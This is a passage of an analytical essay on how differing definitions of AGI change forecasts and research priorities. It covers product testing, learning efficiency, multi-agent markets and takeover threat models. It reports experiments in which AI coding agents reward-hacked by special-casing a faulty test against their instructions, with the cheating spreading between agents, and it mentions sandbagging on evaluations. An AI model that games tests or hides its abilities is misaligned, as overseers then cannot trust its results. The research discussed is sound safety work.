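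Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most, including his own, had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it is early. But 18 months of faster progress than expected is much weaker evidence about when machines will do every job, which is what Erdil's 2040 date refers to.

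Patel accepts part of this distinction. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader who uses AI at work every day and objects that he sees nothing like the predicted change. Patel replies that it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. But Patel argues that AI research is unusually well suited to what models can already do, since laboratories can test an idea by whether it makes training more efficient. The reader's office could therefore stay much the same until shortly before the predicted change.

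### One imagined world, four answers

Suppose it is 31 December 2028 and everyone agrees on these facts. In May, an AI company called Meridian released a model under the headline "Our first AGI". The model passes every written exam anyone sets it, and experienced judges can't tell it from a person in two hours of conversation. But when it controls a robot, it can't finish building a model car, because the smallest parts slip out of the gripper.

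Meridian has also run a three-month trial of its research staff, comparing a team made up only of AI systems with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI team made far more progress, and the directors say they would keep it if they had to choose between the two. Outside the company, AI does 8% of paid work in the United States, measured at 2025 wages, and the economy grew by 4% during the year.

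| Question | Deciding fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI company formally announced AGI? | Meridian's headline | Yes |
| Has one system passed all four tests in Metaculus's strong question? | The unfinished car | No |
| Would a leading company choose AI researchers over the best people without AI? | The trial and the directors' statement | Yes |
| Does AI do at least half of paid work, at 2025 wages? | The share of 8% | No |

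Two forecasters in 2026 could have foreseen this world in every detail and still disagreed about whether AGI would arrive by 2028, because they defined AGI differently. A poll that mixed the four questions might have produced an estimate of a 50% chance of AGI, even though no event in the story has that probability.

A change to the story can alter one answer without altering the others. Meridian's lawyers could change the first answer by deleting a word from the headline. A better gripper could change the second, even if the model stayed the same. If Meridian had kept its trial secret, the third answer would still be "yes", but the people running the market would have no way to know. The fourth would change only after years of change in thousands of firms. The criterion uses 2025 wages so that the share doesn't shrink just because automated work becomes cheap.

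We can also imagine a 2035 in which AI does 60% of paid work but companies have been too nervous to use the word "AGI" in public. The answer to the first question would then be "no" and the answer to the fourth "yes", so the questions don't differ only in difficulty.

### What each view tells a forecaster to watch

On the product view, forecasters would watch releases, launch dates and what executives say. Company leaders have been fairly informative about near-term progress. Todd found them only a little too optimistic over the 18 months he studied, and suggests that events they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

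Declarations are less reliable because they depend on incentives. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to declare AGI without affecting its contract with Microsoft. A forecaster should therefore have judged a declaration more likely from that month, even though the technology had not changed. Releases can also come late. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model stronger than the one it was selling, so someone who watched only products would have underestimated what OpenAI had built.

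A forecaster who holds the algorithm view should look for signs of a new method, especially a sudden gain in data efficiency. Grace and colleagues included one such sign in their survey, an AI that beats novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Another would be a small laboratory matching the leading models with a fraction of their data and chips, because money could not explain its success.

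Discoveries don't come at a steady rate that forecasters can extrapolate, and a company that makes one may keep quiet about it, as Sutskever does about his ideas. They can also be hard to recognise at the time. Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017, since many researchers already saw the value of its central mechanism. A forecaster waiting for a breakthrough in 2015 would have seen most of the pieces but had no particular reason for alarm.

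Data efficiency might also improve too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. If he is right, a forecaster who waits for an efficient learner before taking short timelines seriously will see one only after AI research has been automated. If Bach and Sutskever are right that current methods lack something important, the automated researchers may stall until somebody finds it. This disagreement about order is one of the main reasons people who see the same benchmark scores expect such different dates.

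Treating AGI as a process draws attention to rates, bottlenecks and shares, and some of these figures come from inside AI companies. Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The date when Claude would lead all of that work depends heavily on how the share grows. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it keeps multiplying by 26 every six months, it would have passed 100% in November 2026. A share can't exceed 100%, so the second kind of growth has to slow, and the last few tasks may be much harder than the first.

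Forecasting from a trend also requires an end point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had been predicting when coding would be automated from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They came to think this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they also use AI companies' revenue.

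The most serious weakness of a process forecast is that it can be impossible to disprove. "AGI is arriving gradually" fits an economy that grows by 2% a year and one that grows by 20%. If the effects appear quickly, the forecaster can say the process had been under way for decades, and if they don't appear at all, that it is still under way. A forecast that AGI will take decades has a similar problem unless the forecaster specifies what to measure, because a sceptic in 2035 could always point to an industry that had hardly changed.

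Forecasters can avoid disputes over the definition by stating a quantity, a threshold and a date. Someone who expects slow diffusion could predict that AI will do less than 15% of American paid work, measured at 2025 wages, at the end of 2030. If the figure turned out to be 30%, the prediction would be wrong, whatever anyone called the technology.

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of AI taking over its own development, shows that a forecast can describe a continuous process and still be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The result depended somewhat on the method, and weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a median of 84%. Every version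 showed that progress had so far been slower than the scenario predicted, and by roughly how much.

A series of dated figures also gives forecasters more chances to learn. The first announcement of AGI is a single event, and one outcome can't show whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. Someone who predicts every three months what share of work AI does will have twenty results after five years, although the results won't be fully independent.

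## What should researchers study and measure under each view?

Each view of AGI suggests different research priorities. Forecasters can ask a separate question about each definition, but researchers have limited time and money, so they have to choose what to work on.

### Testing a system before release

On the product view, the urgent task is to test each new system before release and to decide in advance which results would stop the release. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) include this in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, they want researchers to measure "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and to set practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

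An uplift study might give a model to one group of novices and only a search engine to another, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. The developer can then base a decision on whether the result crosses the threshold. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which slowed the release of Astra, worked roughly this way.

Progress would mean tests that better predict what a system will do after release. A model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Casper and colleagues want tests that still work in that case, and want independent testers to have secure access to models. Prediction is also harder when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who wants to know the worst that could happen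 has to try retraining the model for harm before publishing it.

Testing one system at a time can miss abilities that appear only when people combine systems. For example, one office assistant might be able to read confidential files but not send anything, while another can send messages but not open the files. Each might pass a security test, but if someone connects them, the pair can leak the files. Casper and colleagues call for hostile testing of several agents together. They also report that risk management is less mature for groups of agents than for single ones, and that no single company can guarantee an agent's safety.

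A system's surroundings affect what it can do, even when it works alone. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong discussion of an essay with the same title, one commenter asks when people became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. The answer could also be the Stone Age, because people already had the brains and lacked only the right environment, or never, because nobody alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working design. A tester who gives a model a hard problem and a blank page measures ability in this last sense, and may badly underestimate what customers will be able to do with the same model and better tools.

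### Studying how systems learn

Someone who holds the algorithm view would study how much data a system needs, how well it transfers what it has learned to new problems, and why learning works. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) explains the importance of transfer with an imaginary "Kludge AI", built by combining many of the best narrow programs into one system. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. A typical person is also mediocre at some tasks and terrible at most, and is far above average, though not superhuman, at a few. But a person can use what they learn in one field to learn another, which the Kludge AI may not be able to do.

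A learning experiment can reveal this difference, which a list of scores can't. A researcher could teach two systems French until both reach the same standard, then teach them Spanish and count the lessons. Suppose each needed 1,000 lessons for French. If one needs another 1,000 for Spanish and the other needs 300, only the second has transferred much of what it learned. On this view, progress would mean needing fewer lessons for each new subject, even if the systems' best scores stay the same.

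A theory of learning might also let researchers predict how a system will behave before anyone builds it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) points out that people have hardly ever solved a difficult problem on the first attempt without feedback, and that the exceptions relied on far better theory than researchers have for making AI safe. A theory that allowed such predictions would be extremely valuable if the first very powerful AI leaves no second chance.

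Researchers risk developing a theory of the wrong thing. Beren notes that almost nobody predicted today's language models and most earlier research on controlling AI doesn't obviously apply to them. A researcher in 2015 could have spent years studying the safety of ideal agents without learning much that would help with a chatbot.

The algorithm view can also lead researchers to overlook gains from scale, tools and organisation. According to the LessWrong post, AI became capable without coming close to learning from data as efficiently as people do, so anyone who had waited for that efficiency would have missed the change. Better harnesses also raised ARC-AGI-3 scores enormously without any change to the model. The choice between learning methods can depend on the available hardware as well as on their merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived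 in the 2010s largely because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available.

### Markets and institutions for agents

Under the process view, research has to continue after release. If AGI is a learner that keeps developing, last month's test results may no longer describe it, so researchers have to keep retesting it. If AGI is a change in a whole civilisation, they also need to study how people adopt AI and how well society copes when it goes wrong. Casper and colleagues now treat "societal resilience" as a main area of safety research, alongside assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them. This area includes repairing vulnerable software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. They also propose that companies introduce chatbots gradually and study the effects on users' mental health, as researchers do in clinical trials. Under this view,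 progress might mean that hospitals recover from a cyberattack in a day instead of a month, even if no model has become safer.

Researchers should also study groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first appear in a network of agents, and they propose that agents trade services in controlled markets with four layers of protection.

The first layer is the design of the market. Investigators can trace every agent to a legal owner, and an agent that takes on high-stakes work deposits a bond, which it forfeits if it acts maliciously or negligently. Agents pay for the trouble they cause others, such as by filling a shared database with near-duplicates that make it harder to search. If activity suddenly surges, circuit breakers slow or halt trading, as they do on stock exchanges.

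The other layers are minimum standards for each agent, such as a reliable way to shut it down; constant monitoring by people and software; and outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the dealings between agents instead of interpreting one AI's thoughts.

They admit that the market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and that every connection to that world could allow harm. Safety checks cost money and take time, so careless agents may undercut careful ones. They also admit that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could take control of the body that runs the market.

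The layers can catch what others miss only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four missed one harmful act in ten, and the failures were independent, one harmful act in 10,000 would get past them all. But if the traders and monitors all used copies of one model with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the layers fail together, as well as how often each fails.

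Evans and colleagues make a related proposal called institutional alignment. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to have similar roles and matching norms. Some systems would check others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might decide whether another branch of government had assessed risks lawfully. People would still fill some of the roles.

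This short essay does not test whether such institutions would work. In a friendly reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) objects that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that nobody knows which will prevail among AI agents. Holme would rather find out than keep arguing from analogies with human society. The court is a good example of how such analogies can mislead. A human judge has a reputation to protect and can go to prison for taking a bribe, but it is unclear what would deter a copy of a model.

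### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the evidence Holme asks for. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of which used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to write a program and could check it with a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, as if a test of an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer for that test's input. Every agent's instructions forbade this.

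When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. A shared file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, even if it passed by cheating. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems are probably easier to cheat on, which would lead to both more cheats in the file and more cheating by the agents that read it. Vaid dealt with this in a later experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Of the agents that saw none, 44% cheated, compared with 96% of those that saw one.

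When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a sentence taken from the team instructions, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated. That sentence is probably why the rate was so much higher than 7%. So a large part of the rise from 7% to 96% can occur without a teammate if agents get a hint about how the grading works.

Agents were also less likely to copy the cheat when the record showed that an audit had later reversed its acceptance: the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. This suggests that agents partly treat acceptance as permission. But they also see from the cheat that the method works, which may be why rejection doesn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

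This is a problem for both proposals about groups of agents. Evans and colleagues want some AI systems to check others, but Vaid's reviewer did this almost perfectly and the cheating still spread. Tomašev and colleagues would have software verify that an agent has finished a job before paying it. If the check is faulty, the agent gets paid for cheating, and any other agents that see the result can learn that the cheat works. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

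Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, none of it labelled. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread from a single cheater.

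Not every model behaved like GPT-5.6 Luna. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, cheated 58% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, up from 17%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

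The experiments show, as Vaid argues, that testing agents only in isolation can be very misleading, but they don't show that researchers always need a large group of agents. In many of the experiments, Vaid gave an agent a prepared record of its teammates' work. A company could do the same before releasing a model, which would add fairly little to the cost of the tests that the product view already recommends. Researchers need whole networks mainly to learn how far and how fast a behaviour spreads, which depends on who can see whose work.

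### The danger from one system

Research on groups could distract people from the danger of one extremely capable system. Evans and colleagues say that picturing a single dominant mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Yudkowsky, however, thinks one system might learn to do without the human economy. In *AGI Ruin*, he claims that even a modest connection to the outside world would be enough for it to gain overwhelming power. If he is right, bonds and insurance would do little to restrain it, because they work only on an agent that still needs the market.

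Researchers can try to estimate some of the quantities that determine which danger deserves more attention. Beren argues that one AI could pull decisively ahead only if the time it takes to double its ability is much shorter than its lead over its nearest rival. An AI with a 16-week lead and a doubling time of 24 weeks would be about 1.6 times as capable as its rival. If its ability doubled every two weeks, it would be 256 times as capable, at least until the rival began to improve at the same rate. These figures only illustrate the argument, because "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning.

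Beren leaned weakly against the fastest scenarios in January 2026, because training a new model commonly took three to six months. But an AI might improve its harness much faster than its weights, or learn new skills without retraining. Whether one rogue system could do catastrophic harm also depends on whether attack is easier than defence, especially in computer security. These questions are worth researching because the answers would help people with very different views of AGI decide what to do.

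The two research programmes also overlap. Richard Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* that even if someone trains only one AGI, its owners will want to run many copies that share what they learn. They would then have a group of agents to manage. Beren adds that competition could gradually push a population of AIs away from human interests even if each one started out safe, a change that testing any single system at release would miss.

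### The case against AGI as a research goal

Each of these programmes organises research around AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against doing so in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | News reports repeat claims about AGI without asking what the term means |
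| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas make claims hard to test | Researchers described a model's ability to link objects with a wider scene as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | A technical definition hides choices about what matters | Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide the goal, regardless of its merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige but say little about real use |
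| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a system being general and put off deciding what it is for | "Holistic" benchmarks bundle together specific tasks that may not match what users need |
| Normalised exclusion | A few people set goals that affect everyone | Image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years later |

They recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many routes, and give more people a say in choosing them. A specific goal might be to halve the number of mistakes in hospital discharge letters within two years. Pursuing many goals would mean, for example, sharing computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI. The people with a say would include users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

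The advice to be specific is the most convincing, because two research groups can't check whether they agree about a goal that neither has spelled out. It is harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from the idea of AGI, because researchers would chase benchmark scores without it if high scores brought them jobs and funding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their case with examples and earlier studies, but don't measure whether research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research.

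They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They concede this might avoid some of the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with openly examining disagreements about goals and risks. But they think people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing many goals. They also think the term now carries so many hopes and fears that even a careful definition would feed hype.

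### What a vague goal can do

One reply is that a shared goal has brought together people who would otherwise have worked apart. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular approach, and he wanted to separate them. The variety of people at the early AGI conferences is good evidence that one vague goal can support many methods. This evidence doesn't fully answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want many goals as well as many methods.

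Goertzel's account also partly supports their side. He says a main reason he built the community was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects, which is the sort of incentive they warn about. He believes his efforts had a serious effect, but admits that nobody can know how the field would have developed without them.

The term has also helped draw attention to risk. When MIRI published the interview in 2013, it was trying to create a field of research on making advanced AI safe, and Muehlhauser wanted to learn from Goertzel's experience. People worried about a kind of machine that did not yet exist needed a name for it. MIRI argued that useful work often comes before a precise definition, as it did with numbers and self-driving cars. It chose a working definition based on whether machines could do economically important jobs, and expected to replace that definition within 20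 years as AGI drew nearer.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept in a footnote that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some situations, such as the response to climate change. Someone who expects AGI to endanger everybody would say that AGI is another such situation. But the shared goal would then be to prevent a disaster, which researchers can work towards without trying to build AGI.

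If researchers do want one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. An advantage of this goal is that researchers already know how to test whether a tool helps patients or customers. But the goal as stated is at least as vague as AGI, and adopting it wouldn't change much at OpenAI, which already says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

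The vagueness of the term AGI causes more problems now that AI meets some definitions of it but not others. In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the essay that prompted the LessWrong discussion, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner recommends naming a specific milestone instead and explaining why it would matter.

Her examples call for different kinds of research. Investigators concerned about AI taking over AI research need measurements from inside AI companies. AI as adaptable as a person could cause permanent job losses, so labour economists would want to know how quickly systems learn new work. Cotra's milestone, AI that can survive without people, requires research on robots and factories as well as on models. The possibility that an AI is conscious, or matters morally for some other reason, calls for research on minds and welfare, and those researchers would learn very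 little from a higher score on a test of office work.
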